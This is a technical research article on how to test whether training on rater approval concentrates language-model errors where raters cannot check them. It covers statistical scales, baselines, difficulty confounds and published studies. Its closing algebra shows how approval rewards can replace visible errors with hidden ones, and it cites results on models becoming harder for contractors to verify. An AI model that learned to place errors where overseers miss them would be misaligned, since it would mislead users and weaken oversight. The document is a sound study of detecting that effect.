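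Collecting more answers per prompt reduces the variance only up to a limit, and reducing it further requires new prompts. In an example Miller works through, collecting two answers instead of one cuts the variance by a third, collecting six cuts it by five ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

None of this covers errors in the gold labels. If a judge model supplies those labels, the results depend on which model is used and how its instructions are worded. In two applications, Messing (2026) found that standard errors that ignored this variation were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*).

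### Obvious and elusive errors before and after training

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang et al., November 2026) compares model errors on obvious and elusive items before and after reinforcement learning. The dataset has 2,728 questions about images. Of these, 1,114 concern obvious errors, 715 concern elusive ones and 899 contain no false detail. Some questions ask whether a statement matches the picture, and others ask for a short answer or a correction. Pang and colleagues kept all questions about the same image in the same split, so no test image appeared in training.

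They trained three models that can read images, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. The training algorithm, DAPO, samples eight answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely. The reward depended only on whether an answer was correct. A response that matched the human-reviewed reference answer passed automatically, and a separate model compared the others with the reference. The experiment therefore had models trained on ground truth, but none trained on rater approval to compare them with.

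Their summary measure, the relative error-reduction gap, is the share of obvious errors that training removed minus the share of elusive errors it removed. The other measures in this table come from their published accuracies. Arrows run from the baseline to the model after accuracy-only training.

| Model | Errors, obvious | Errors, elusive | Difference, points | Ratio | Odds ratio | Relative gap, points |
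|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.6% → 23.4% | 72.1% → 55.5% | 22.5 → 32.1 | 1.45 → 2.37 | 2.63 → 4.08 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.0% → 17.4% | 62.1% → 41.1% | 28.1 → 23.6 | 1.83 → 2.35 | 3.18 → 3.30 | 14.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 46.6% → 19.4% | 67.3% → 43.2% | 20.7 → 23.8 | 1.44 → 2.23 | 2.35 → 3.16 | 22.6 |

Elusive errors became less common in all three models, but obvious errors fell by a larger proportion. For two of the models, the skew grew on every scale. No rater's approval was involved, so growing skew alone can't show that a model has learned to exploit raters. The skew may instead grow because work that is hard to check is often also hard to do.

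Pang and colleagues give no standard errors. If they held out a fifth of the items and scored one answer to each, an unpaired comparison would have a standard error of about 0.33 on the log odds scale. The largest increase in the table, from 2.63 to 4.08, is 0.44 on that scale, so it would not be statistically significant. Repeated answers and pairing would improve the precision, but the table's estimates are still rough.

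The choice of training algorithm also affects the relative gap. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap was 22.6 points with DAPO, 20.2 with GRPO and 10.1 with PPO, though all three rewarded correctness. An approval-trained arm and a ground-truth arm that used different algorithms could therefore differ this much because of the algorithms alone.

Pang and colleagues also trained the models with a reward weighted by verifiability. This reward penalises a wrong answer more heavily when fewer people had judged that item correctly, and it adjusts the penalty during training. It raised accuracy on elusive items by a further 6 to 10 points over accuracy-only training.

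The accuracies don't measure how easily people notice errors in text the models write, so Pang and colleagues tested that on the 8-billion-parameter model. The baseline and the two trained versions described the same images, using a prompt that urged them to "make bold inferences" about unclear details. The researchers picked 100 false sentences from each version. Ten people then judged whether each sentence matched its image, without knowing which version wrote it.

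| Version | False sentences detected | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds |
| Accuracy-only training | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds |
| Verifiability-weighted reward | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds |

The drop from 70% to 60% suggests that accuracy-only training made the remaining errors harder to see, but the test was small. If the 100 sentences are the independent units, the interval for the change runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 3. Treating the 1,000 judgements as independent would narrow the interval to a fall of 6 to 14 points, but they aren't independent, because some sentences are easier than others for everyone. The 17-point advantage of the weighted reward over accuracy-only training is more certain, with an interval from about 5 to 30 points even when sentences are the independent units.

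Ten raters is also a small sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a package that reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15. The detection rates leave out false alarms, and participants saw only ten correct sentences for every hundred false ones. The researchers found the errors by inspecting the descriptions, so the set of errors tested may lack those that are hardest to see.

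### When the scales disagree

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the skew grew depends on how it is measured. Accuracy rose from 65.99% to 82.56% on obvious items and from 37.87% to 58.93% on elusive ones. Training removed 48.7% of the obvious errors and 33.9% of the elusive ones, so the skew grew as measured by the relative gap. But the difference in error rates shrank from 28.1 points to 23.6, and the odds ratio barely changed, from 3.18 to 3.30. The relative gap always has the same sign as the change in the ratio of error rates, so agreement between these two measures isn't independent evidence.

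Arithmetic alone can produce this kind of disagreement between the ratio and the difference. Suppose training halves every error rate, from 20% to 10% on easy parts and from 40% to 20% on hard parts. The ratio stays at 2, but the difference falls from 20 points to 10. If training instead takes 10 points off both rates, the difference stays the same and the ratio rises to 3. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the general rule that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. So if a model starts with a higher error rate on hard parts and training reduces its errors, the skew will change on at least one of these scales, whatever the reward.

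Epidemiologists have the same problem when they measure how two exposures combine. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study in which smoking multiplied lung cancer risk by 21.7, asbestos exposure multiplied it by 10.2, and the two together multiplied it by 43.1. If the effects multiplied, the combined figure would be about 221, and if they added, it would be 30.9. The data are consistent with adding, so the exposures act independently on an additive scale but partly offset each other on a multiplicative one. The paper calls an interaction removable if a change of scale makes it disappear. An effect that reverses direction is not removable. If errors rise in hard parts while they fall in easy parts, the skew grows on every sensible scale. In Pang and colleagues' data both rates fell, so the choice of scale matters.

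If researchers assign rewards to copies of a model at random, they can measure the reward's effect on each error rate without relying on a particular scale. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) showed in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that random assignment can remove the dependence on the outcome's scale in before-and-after comparisons with a control group. But whether the reward's effect is larger in hard parts than in easy parts still depends on the scale.

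Researchers therefore have to choose a scale that fits their question. The difference in error rates is best for estimating how many extra errors a user will meet in places they can't check. *Annual Research Review*, on developmental disorders, likewise recommends additive scales for public health and multiplicative ones for studying causes that act in stages.

For testing whether raters' blind spots shaped the model, the log odds ratio has a particular advantage. Under the penalised objective, ideal training multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/β). If raters approve every correct output and catch an error with probability V, a correct output earns an average reward of 1 and a faulty one earns 1 − V. Training then subtracts V/β from the log odds of an error, so the skew rises by

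(V in easy parts − V in hard parts) / β

A reward for true correctness penalizes errors equally in easy and hard parts, so it subtracts 1/β from the log odds of error in both and doesn't change the log odds ratio. The difference and ratio of the error rates would generally change even with this ideal training. The approval-trained counts in the worked test match the formula's prediction if β is 1 and raters catch 81% of errors in easy parts and 8% in hard ones.

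Actual training only approximates this ideal, and pooling prompts of different difficulty can shift the odds ratio even when every prompt's log odds move by the same amount, so the ground-truth arm is still necessary. The log odds ratio is still the best default for the main test. Before seeing any results, researchers should commit to it and state how small a change they would treat as no change, because a nonsignificant result from a small sample is not evidence of equal skew. Publishing the error rate in every cell lets readers calculate the other scales. In the review of medical trials, 45 of 52 articles reported only relative scales.

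### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline comes from earlier than the start of the training under study, the comparison will include the effects of other training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), for example, traces the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking a step. Many researchers had credited reinforcement learning with teaching models this habit. In OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage, the word appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens (word pieces) after initial training on general text. A later stage with more specialised data raised the rate to 4.03. Reinforcement learning later raised it from about 5.1 to 12.7.

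Reinforcement learning made an existing habit about two and a half times as common as it was in the model that training started from. If we compare with the first of these checkpoints instead, reinforcement learning seems to have created the habit. In 17 of 18 runs that started from models that didn't use the word, the word was still nearly absent after reinforcement learning.

A very early checkpoint is also a poor baseline because it gets almost everything wrong. After its first stage of training, OLMo-3 solved 0.1% of a set of competition maths problems. When error rates are near 100% in both the easy and hard parts, the difference between them is close to zero, so nearly any later checkpoint looks more skewed. An unsuitable prompt can have a similar effect. Kou and colleagues note that one base model scored only 10.8% partly because of the prompt template they used.

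Even the right checkpoint may have inherited some skew. Of 14 models that didn't use "wait", 13 began using it after learning from other models' written reasoning. A baseline fine-tuned on answers from an approval-trained model might acquire that model's pattern of errors in the same way, and a test that starts from that baseline would miss it. Reporting the skew at one or two earlier checkpoints reveals this inheritance, as long as the main comparison stays fixed.

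### Many checkpoints and many tests

A series of checkpoints can show whether the skew grows steadily, whereas two checkpoints show only a single change. The rate of "wait" in OLMo-3 climbed from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900 and ended at 12.4, so a researcher who used the peak would have reported a much larger rise than one who used the final model's rate. Kou and colleagues tested whether the rate tended to rise with the training step across the whole series, and fixed their predictions before the main run.

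Averaging scores over neighbouring checkpoints also reduces noise. Wang compared two training runs on 500 software problems, where run B was ahead of run A at every step. A paired comparison with one answer per question gave a z-score of 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each question's score over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Wang also warns that a smooth training curve can mislead, because every point uses the same questions and the curve does not show the uncertainty from choosing them. To test a trend in skew, researchers should resample the prompts and recalculate the entire curve each time.

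Resampling prompts does not measure how much results vary between training runs. Kou and colleagues point out that each openly released series they studied came from a single run, so their intervals cover only the variation from sampling answers. A claim about the general effects of approval training needs several runs with different random seeds in each arm, and an analysis that treats each run as one observation.

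With 20 checkpoints, three scales and three kinds of hard-to-check material (code, citations and buried steps), there are 180 possible tests, and about nine will be significant at the 5% level even if nothing has changed. Naming one scale and one final checkpoint in advance reduces the 180 tests to three. Holm's correction adjusts for the tests that remain. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest and requires the first to be below 0.05/3, the second below 0.05/2 and the third below 0.05, stopping at the first failure. The evalci library applies the correction to all comparisons, including any that a researcher might prefer to leave out.

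### Noise in the verifiability scores

Mislabelling parts as hard or easy usually makes the skew look smaller. Suppose 20% of the parts in each group of the worked test belong in the other group. The measured baseline error rates become 24% and 36% instead of 20% and 40%, and after training they become 15.6% and 32.4% instead of 10% and 38%. The change in the log odds ratio falls from 0.73 to 0.38, about half its true size.

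The standard error falls too, from 0.16 to 0.15, so the estimate looks slightly more precise even though it is further from the truth. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* describes the same problem in genetics, where noise in one variable weakens its measured interaction with another and reduces the power to detect it. In the worked test, the researchers would need about three times as many outputs to recover the original z-score. Pang and colleagues labelled each item using only five people's judgements, so their figures may understate the gap between truly obvious and truly elusive items.

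Labelling mistakes tend to weaken the measured skew only when they are unrelated to the model's errors, and EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes exceptions even then. Scorers who know where the trained model went wrong could inflate the skew instead.

Researchers can estimate the noise by having a second group of raters rescore some of the parts. If the two sets of scores agree poorly, the true skew is probably larger than the measured one. *Regression dilution bias* (Berglund, 2012) explains how to use such repeated measurements to correct the slope of a simple linear regression, and describes situations where the correction is inappropriate. A logistic regression with interactions needs a more elaborate correction, so researchers should always report the uncorrected estimate beside the corrected one.

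## Hard to check is often hard to do

A skew can be large and precisely measured and still have nothing to do with raters. Proving a theorem is hard, and so is checking someone else's proof. A model that no rater ever judged could therefore make most of its mistakes in proofs that few people can check. The argument for this difficulty confound runs as follows:

- Models make more mistakes on harder work.
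- Harder work is harder to check.
- So mistakes gather where checks fail, whatever the training rewarded.

Even if harder work tends to contain more mistakes and tends to be harder to check, mistakes aren't necessarily more common in work that is hard to check. If mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 with difficulty, and difficulty has a correlation of 0.5 with being hard to check, the correlation between mistakes and being hard to check can be anything from −0.5 to 1. It has to be positive only if the squares of the first two correlations add up to more than 1, as they do when both exceed 0.71. The strength of each correlation varies a good deal with the kind of work.

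### Thirty-two models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as rearranging an agenda. Some models were "raw", and developers had "shaped up" the others with instruction tuning, human feedback or both. The results are now dated, because all 32 models are from 2020 to 2023 and lack the extended reasoning and tools of current systems.

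The researchers put all five tasks on one difficulty scale from 0 to 100, calibrated to match volunteers' estimates of the percentage of people who would fail. A three-letter anagram scored 18, and a jumble of the word "acknowledgements" scored 97. The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and text that didn't answer the question.

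All the models were correct less often on harder questions, which supports the first step of the argument. But even at the lowest difficulty level, no LLaMA model answered 60% of the questions correctly.

The shaped-up models gave more correct answers than the raw ones and also more wrong answers, because they avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. It also rarely increased with difficulty, although declining to answer would have been most useful on hard questions.

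Raters' approval can't be the only cause of this pattern. The shaped-up BLOOM models showed it too, and they were only fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks, with no human feedback.

Declining fewer questions after tuning also complicates any measure of skew. Suppose a raw model faces 100 hard questions, gets 20 right, declines 50 and gets 30 wrong. After tuning, it gets 30 right, declines 5 and gets 65 wrong. Its errors per question more than double, from 30% to 65%, but its errors per attempted answer rise only from 60% to 68%. Researchers should report both figures, because errors per question can rise steeply on hard questions just because the model declines less often.

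In a second human study, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked people to judge the models' outputs. According to the news site Futurism, the participants were wrong between 10% and 40% of the time. On addition, they accepted few enough wrong answers for safe use only when the questions were easy. On anagrams, they did so across a wider range of difficulty. On the other three tasks, they approved too many wrong answers even when the questions were easy. Participants could tell which questions were difficult but did not reject more answers to them.

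### Models since 2025

Newer models still fail on hard tasks, but a task's difficulty for people now predicts their failures less well. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5, the best of six frontier models, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Raters could easily check these answers, so the errors gathered in the opposite place from where we would expect them if tasks that are hard to check are also hard to do. *EuroExec* (2026) sorted business decisions with an automatic difficulty filter and found that the best models solved barely half of even the easiest group.

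Errors can also cluster for reasons that have little to do with how hard a task is for people. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) studied a small model that reads text from screenshots. On new screens, 93.2% of its errors fell on elements it had misread before, though those elements made up only 36% of its reads. Its error rate on them was about 24 times its rate on other elements.

Models also still guess when they don't know the answer. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 set a record of 57% accuracy on a knowledge benchmark in April 2026, but when it lacked the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten instead of abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute this to scoring by accuracy alone. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05,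 while "I don't know" scores zero.

### Whether harder work is harder to check

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 language models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge one another's solutions. The judges were more accurate on the benchmarks where the solvers did well. That does not by itself show that hard work is hard to check, because accuracy also counts the correct solutions the judges accepted. It can be high on an easy benchmark even if they catch few errors.

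*Hard2Verify* (2025) has a similar ambiguity. Three models wrote solutions to frontier maths problems and then judged the steps of their own solutions. Their judgments were correct more often than their steps were. This shows some skill, because a judge that accepted every step would be right only as often as the steps were, but it doesn't show how many of the false steps the models caught.

Verifiability depends only on how well judges catch wrong answers, which *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured separately from how well they accept correct ones. In the study, 15 models attempted 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged samples of one another's answers. A problem's difficulty was the models' average failure rate over 64 attempts each. As problems became harder, judges rejected more of the correct answers, but the share of wrong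 answers they caught did not consistently rise or fall.

This is the most direct test of the argument's second step, and the step fails, at least when the raters are models. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems their own solutions were often wrong, so they rejected correct work. But two wrong answers usually differ, so a judge with a wrong solution would still usually reject someone else's wrong answer.

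Rejecting correct answers also weakens training on hard work. If raters approve correct answers only with probability t, a correct answer's average reward exceeds a wrong one's by

t + V − 1

If verifiability V is 0.6 for all problems, the difference is 0.55 on easy problems, where t is 0.95, and 0.30 on hard problems, where t is 0.70. Approval training then discourages errors about half as strongly on the hard problems, even though raters catch the same share of errors on both.

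Experts also make mistakes on hard questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would be marked wrong on those 16. Faulty reference answers can therefore raise the measured error rate on hard questions even when the model makes no errors.

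### When doing and checking come apart

How hard a task is to do and how hard it is to check are least related when they depend on different things. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei) collects some tasks that are easier to check than to do and others that are harder to check than to do, and several of them appear in this table.

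| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to do** | Add two small numbers | Copy a page number from a rare book; propose a new diet |
| **Hard to do** | Factor a huge number; solve a Sudoku | Prove a new theorem |

A model with the rare book in its input only has to copy the number, but a rater without the book can't check it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats such cases as a separate class, in which the answer is fixed once the checker has a missing piece of context. A rater given the page could check the number in seconds. No such document exists for the diet, because finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

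A private fact is harder to classify because it is easy to state but may be hard to get right. *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. The birthday belongs in the "easy to do" row only for a model whose training data included it, so researchers should measure difficulty by the model's success rate rather than by how simple the question looks.

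Some tasks stay fairly easy to check as they get harder to do. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls, mostly searches, that one model made on a benchmark of obscure facts. Finding a candidate answer took about 75 calls and checking one took 18, and across benchmarks the gap widened with difficulty. But Lu and colleagues found that judging helped much less on factual or specialist questions, where the judge needs nearly the same knowledge as the solver, than on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school maths. Difficulty is therefore a more serious confound for a test built on specialist facts than for one built on puzzles.

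### Why a reward for the truth can widen the skew

Ideal training on correctness leaves the log odds ratio unchanged, but real training takes many small steps, and their size depends on how often the model already succeeds. If p is the probability of success on some part, and training adjusts the log odds of success directly, then

change in expected reward per unit of log odds = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.0475 when it succeeds 5% of the time, so the model learns to avoid errors about five times as fast in the first case. If the work it nearly always gets wrong is also harder to check, its errors will become more concentrated in hard-to-check work even with no rater involved.

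Algorithms that compare several attempts at one question make this worse, because they learn nothing when every attempt fails. If a model makes eight attempts at a question it gets right half the time, it will produce both right and wrong answers 99% of the time. At a 2% success rate, that falls to 15%.

The slope shrinks again as p approaches 1, so accuracy on hard parts may catch up later. A model that starts at 80% on easy parts and 60% on hard ones learns the hard ones faster at first. This may be why, of the three models Pang and colleagues trained on accuracy alone, the one that began with the highest accuracy on obvious items had the smallest increase in the odds ratio between elusive and obvious errors.

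A correctness reward can also turn refusals into errors. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents by reinforcement learning. Agents trained without unanswerable questions declined to answer only 0.5% of the time. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, agents declined 52.2% of the time, but their accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reviews experiments in which reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to call tools they didn't have, even when they were trained only on school maths. Guesses that replace refusals will mostly be on questions the model can't answer, and many of those are also hard for raters to check.

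The choice of training tasks has a similar effect. Developers can reward true correctness only where they can check it. Wei argues that how easily a model learns a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and expects models to become much better at verifiable tasks than at others. A model trained this way would improve most on tasks with good checks, and its errors on other tasks would remain.

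The errors that remain may also be subtler. In *Variation in Verification*, one judge caught 68% of the wrong maths answers from an older 8-billion-parameter model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. The weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while the stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. This compares different models, so it can't show how training changed any one of them.

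Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a single model to solve grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on questions the model couldn't reliably solve. The solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. A model can thus become harder to check, most of all on hard problems, even when raters play no part in its training.

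### Matching on difficulty

The simplest remedy is to compare hard-to-check parts with easy-to-check parts that are equally hard to do. In an invented example, researchers label 2,000 parts written by each of two trained models. They call a part "easy work" if the baseline model usually got it right and "hard work" if it usually didn't.

| | Parts | Errors, model A | Errors, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
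| Easy work, easy to check | 800 | 80 (10%) | 120 (15%) |
| Easy work, hard to check | 200 | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| Hard work, easy to check | 200 | 100 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Hard work, hard to check | 800 | 400 (50%) | 360 (45%) |
| **All easy to check** | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 180 (18%) |
| **All hard to check** | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 420 (42%) |

Both models have a raw skew of 24 points, or 1.19 on the log odds scale. In model A, the skew disappears when the researchers compare work of equal difficulty, because the model's error rate depends only on difficulty and its hard-to-check parts contain more hard work. In model B, a gap of 15 points remains at both levels of difficulty. The combined log odds ratio is zero for model A, give or take 0.27, and 0.76 for model B, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 1.00.

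Researchers would still have to compare model B's remaining skew with that of a ground-truth arm. Two levels of difficulty are also coarse, so if the hard-to-check parts are the hardest ones in the "hard work" group, some of the 15 points still come from difficulty. Finer groups reduce this problem but soon contain too few parts to compare. Even in this example, pairing each part with one of equal difficulty would leave 1,200 of the 2,000 without a match.

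### Difficulty scores that contain the effect

Matching on difficulty can also remove a real effect if the difficulty score comes from people. Someone who can't answer a specialist question usually can't check an answer to it either, so a score based on how often people fail also partly measures how often raters miss errors. After matching on that score, the remaining parts differ too little in verifiability for a useful comparison.

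Pang and colleagues measure verifiability by the share of people who judged an image and a statement correctly, and some of their questions ask the model to make that same judgement. In this extreme case, human difficulty and verifiability are the same number, so adjusting for one removes all variation in the other.

A regression can do the same thing less visibly. Suppose errors rise only because raters miss them, and the researchers have two noisy measures of how often raters miss them. One, labelled "verifiability", averages five people's judgements of each part, and the other, labelled "human difficulty", averages 50. A linear regression that includes both weights each in proportion to its precision, so human difficulty gets ten elevenths of the effect and verifiability gets one eleventh. The researchers would probably conclude, wrongly, that difficulty explained nearly all of the rise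 in errors.

The difficulty score should therefore come from models that haven't had approval training. *Variation in Verification* uses models' pass rates, which avoids human judgements, but all 15 of its models had been instruction-tuned. If approval training had pushed their errors into hard-to-check places, those places would look more difficult, and adjusting for the score would again remove the effect being tested. The baseline model's own pass rate is safer.

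### The baseline's error rate, crossed items and the ground-truth arm

Using the baseline's pass rate requires many attempts at each part. Suppose the baseline fails 40% of the time on every easy-to-check part and 60% of the time on every hard-to-check part, and researchers estimate these rates from four attempts per part. They then match parts that the baseline failed exactly twice. These parts all appear to have a 50% failure rate, but on new attempts the baseline will still fail 40% of the time on the easy-to-check parts and 60% of the time on the hard-to-check ones. The matched parts therefore still show a 20-point skew, all of it due to difficulty. Such mismatches are much rarer with 64 attempts per part, the number used in *Variation in Verification*.

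Asking the same questions before and after training holds their difficulty fixed, so difficulty can't explain an overall rise in errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used this design and found that warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. A skew test, however, measures whether errors rise more on some questions than on others, and difficulty could still explain that difference because hard questions may be more sensitive to any change in the model.

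Another remedy is to choose equal numbers of items for each cell of the factoring and page-number table above, so that difficulty and verifiability are uncorrelated. Difficulty then can't produce a skew through the mix of items. But these items are unusual. Factoring and copying page numbers draw on different skills, and training may improve one more than the other for reasons unrelated to the raters. Changing the raters' tools but not the task avoids this problem.

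The ground-truth arm addresses more rival explanations at once than any other comparison, because it uses the same questions and has the same slow progress on hard work. Wen and colleagues trained such an arm as a follow-up to their main experiment. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people approved, rose much less in that arm than under the reward that stood in for human approval, whereas difficulty alone would have affected both arms.

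The two arms also differed in their explanations. On the question-answering task, training on correctness did not reward the model for better explanations, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure". Some of the difference in approval may therefore come from the quality of the explanations rather than from where the errors are. Scoring the parts in a plain standard form as well as in the original wording helps to separate these two effects.

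Weak tests can also make the comparison misleading. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on program tests that let some wrong code through. On the tasks with the leakiest tests, 94.6% of the rewarded programs were wrong, counting only groups of attempts where some passed and others failed. A ground-truth arm trained on those tasks would in effect be a second approval arm with a program as its rater. If the tests and the human raters missed the same errors, subtracting one arm's results from the other's would hide the effect the researchers were looking for. They should audit the tests before training and leave out tasks where wrong programs pass.

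## Removing checkable errors versus placing errors where checks fail

Suppose a model's skew grew under raters' approval but barely moved in the ground-truth arm, and researchers have ruled out difficulty as the cause. The raters are then probably responsible, but training could have produced the skew in two ways. In selective removal, training only removed the errors raters catch. In placement, it increased errors in hard-to-check places above the baseline or made the text around errors harder to check. The same reward can produce either result, as a few lines of algebra show.

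### Removal

Take a question with only one way of going wrong, and let p be the probability that the baseline model errs on it. Raters approve every right answer and catch a wrong one with probability v. Ideal training again multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes as updating a prior on evidence. The rescaling cancels out of the odds:

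odds of error after training = [p · e^((1 − v)/β)] / [(1 − p) · e^(1/β)] = odds before × e^(−v/β)

The log odds of an error therefore fall by v/β. The drop is 1/β for an error that raters always catch and zero for one they never catch. No error rate rises, because v can't be negative.

Suppose 1/β is 4 and the model answers 1,000 easy-to-check questions and 1,000 hard-to-check ones. It starts with a 30% error rate on both kinds. Raters catch 90% of the errors on the easy-to-check questions and 10% of the errors on the hard-to-check ones.

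| | Errors before | Errors after | Approved errors before | Approved errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 300 | 12 | 30 | 1 |
| Hard to check | 300 | 223 | 270 | 201 |
| Total | 600 | 235 | 300 | 202 |

Training raised the skew from zero to 3.2 on the log odds scale, a huge change. By any ordinary standard the training still helped, because both kinds of error became rarer and raters approved a third fewer wrong answers than before.

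The false positive rate, however, rises from 50% to 86%, because most of the errors that raters used to catch are gone. The share of all answers that are wrong but approved by raters falls from 15% to 10%. Researchers need both measures, because someone who looked only at the false positive rate might conclude that the model had learned to fool people.

The guarantee that no error rate rises depends on raters approving right answers. If they approve them only with probability t, the log odds of an error fall by (t + v − 1)/β, so errors become more likely when t + v is below 1. For example, if raters reject 30% of the right answers to a technical question because the answers look odd (t = 0.7), catch only 10% of the wrong ones (v = 0.1), and 1/β is 4, the log odds of an error rise by 0.8. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a theoretical study of noisy checkers that found the same threshold.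 In that study, wrong answers spread if the checker accepts them more often than right ones and otherwise die out.

### One prompt, two ways to be wrong

Most prompts allow more than one mistake, as the request for a median program did. Removing one mistake frees probability for the others.

Suppose the model gives a correct answer with probability 0.40, a visible error with probability 0.40 and a hidden error with probability 0.20. Raters catch the visible error 90% of the time and the hidden one 10% of the time. 1/β is again 4.

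| | Correct | Visible error | Hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average reward from raters | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability × e^(4 × reward) | 21.84 | 0.60 | 7.32 |
| Probability after training on approval | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Probability after training on correctness | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 73%, a large improvement, but hidden errors also rise, from 20% to 25%. Visible errors fall from 40% to 2%. Most of that drop is matched by the gain in accuracy, and the rest by the increase in hidden errors.

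A reward for correctness gives both errors zero, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the hidden error stays half as common as the visible one. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, states the general rule that the ratio of two outputs' probabilities after ideal training equals their starting ratio times e^(difference in reward/β). When the reward is raters' approval, the ratio of hidden to visible errors rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × e^(4 × 0.8), or about 12.

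An analysis that lumps all wrong answers together will miss changes in the mix of wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models training on noisy verdicts, splits the penalty for moving away from the starting model into separate terms for the total share of bad answers, the mix within the good answers, and the mix within the bad ones. If a checker were equally likely to accept every wrong answer, ideal training would not change the mix of wrong answers. Here the mix changes because some errors are easier to catch than others.

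As 1/β grows from zero, an answer becomes more common as long as its reward is above the model's current average reward. That average starts at 0.62, below the hidden error's reward of 0.9, so the hidden error becomes more common at first. The average rises as 1/β grows, and the hidden error stops becoming more common once the average reaches 0.9.

| 1/β | Correct | Visible error | Hidden error |
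|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| 2.3 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| 4 | 73% | 2% | 25% |
| 8 | 82% | under 0.1% | 18% |
| 20 | 94% | 0% | 6% |

The hidden error peaks at about 26% and drops back below its starting level once 1/β passes 6.9. A researcher who tested only a late checkpoint would find fewer hidden errors than at baseline and might conclude that training had not replaced checkable errors with hidden ones. If raters never caught the hidden error, it would earn the same reward as the correct answer and rise towards one third without falling back.

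A model that starts out accurate may show no rise in hidden errors at any point. If it begins with 90% correct answers, 2% visible errors and 8% hidden ones, its average reward is already 0.974, and the hidden errors decline from the first step. The raters' blind spot is the same as in the first case, but this model has few visible errors to replace.

So a rise in hidden errors above the baseline, unlike a growing skew alone, is evidence that training has replaced visible errors with hidden ones. As long as raters approve right answers, hidden errors can increase only through such replacement. Researchers can confirm this by comparing answers to the same prompts before and after training, since the new hidden errors should appear mostly where the baseline made visible ones. If they appear where the baseline was right, the likelier cause is that raters rejected good answers.

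### Selection is enough

Neither calculation assumes that the model has information about what raters can check, because the formula contains only starting probabilities and rewards. Filtering answers can produce the same effect without any training. If someone samples answers from the untrained model in the three-answer example and discards the ones raters reject, 62% of the answers remain, and 29% of those are hidden errors, compared with 20% before filtering.

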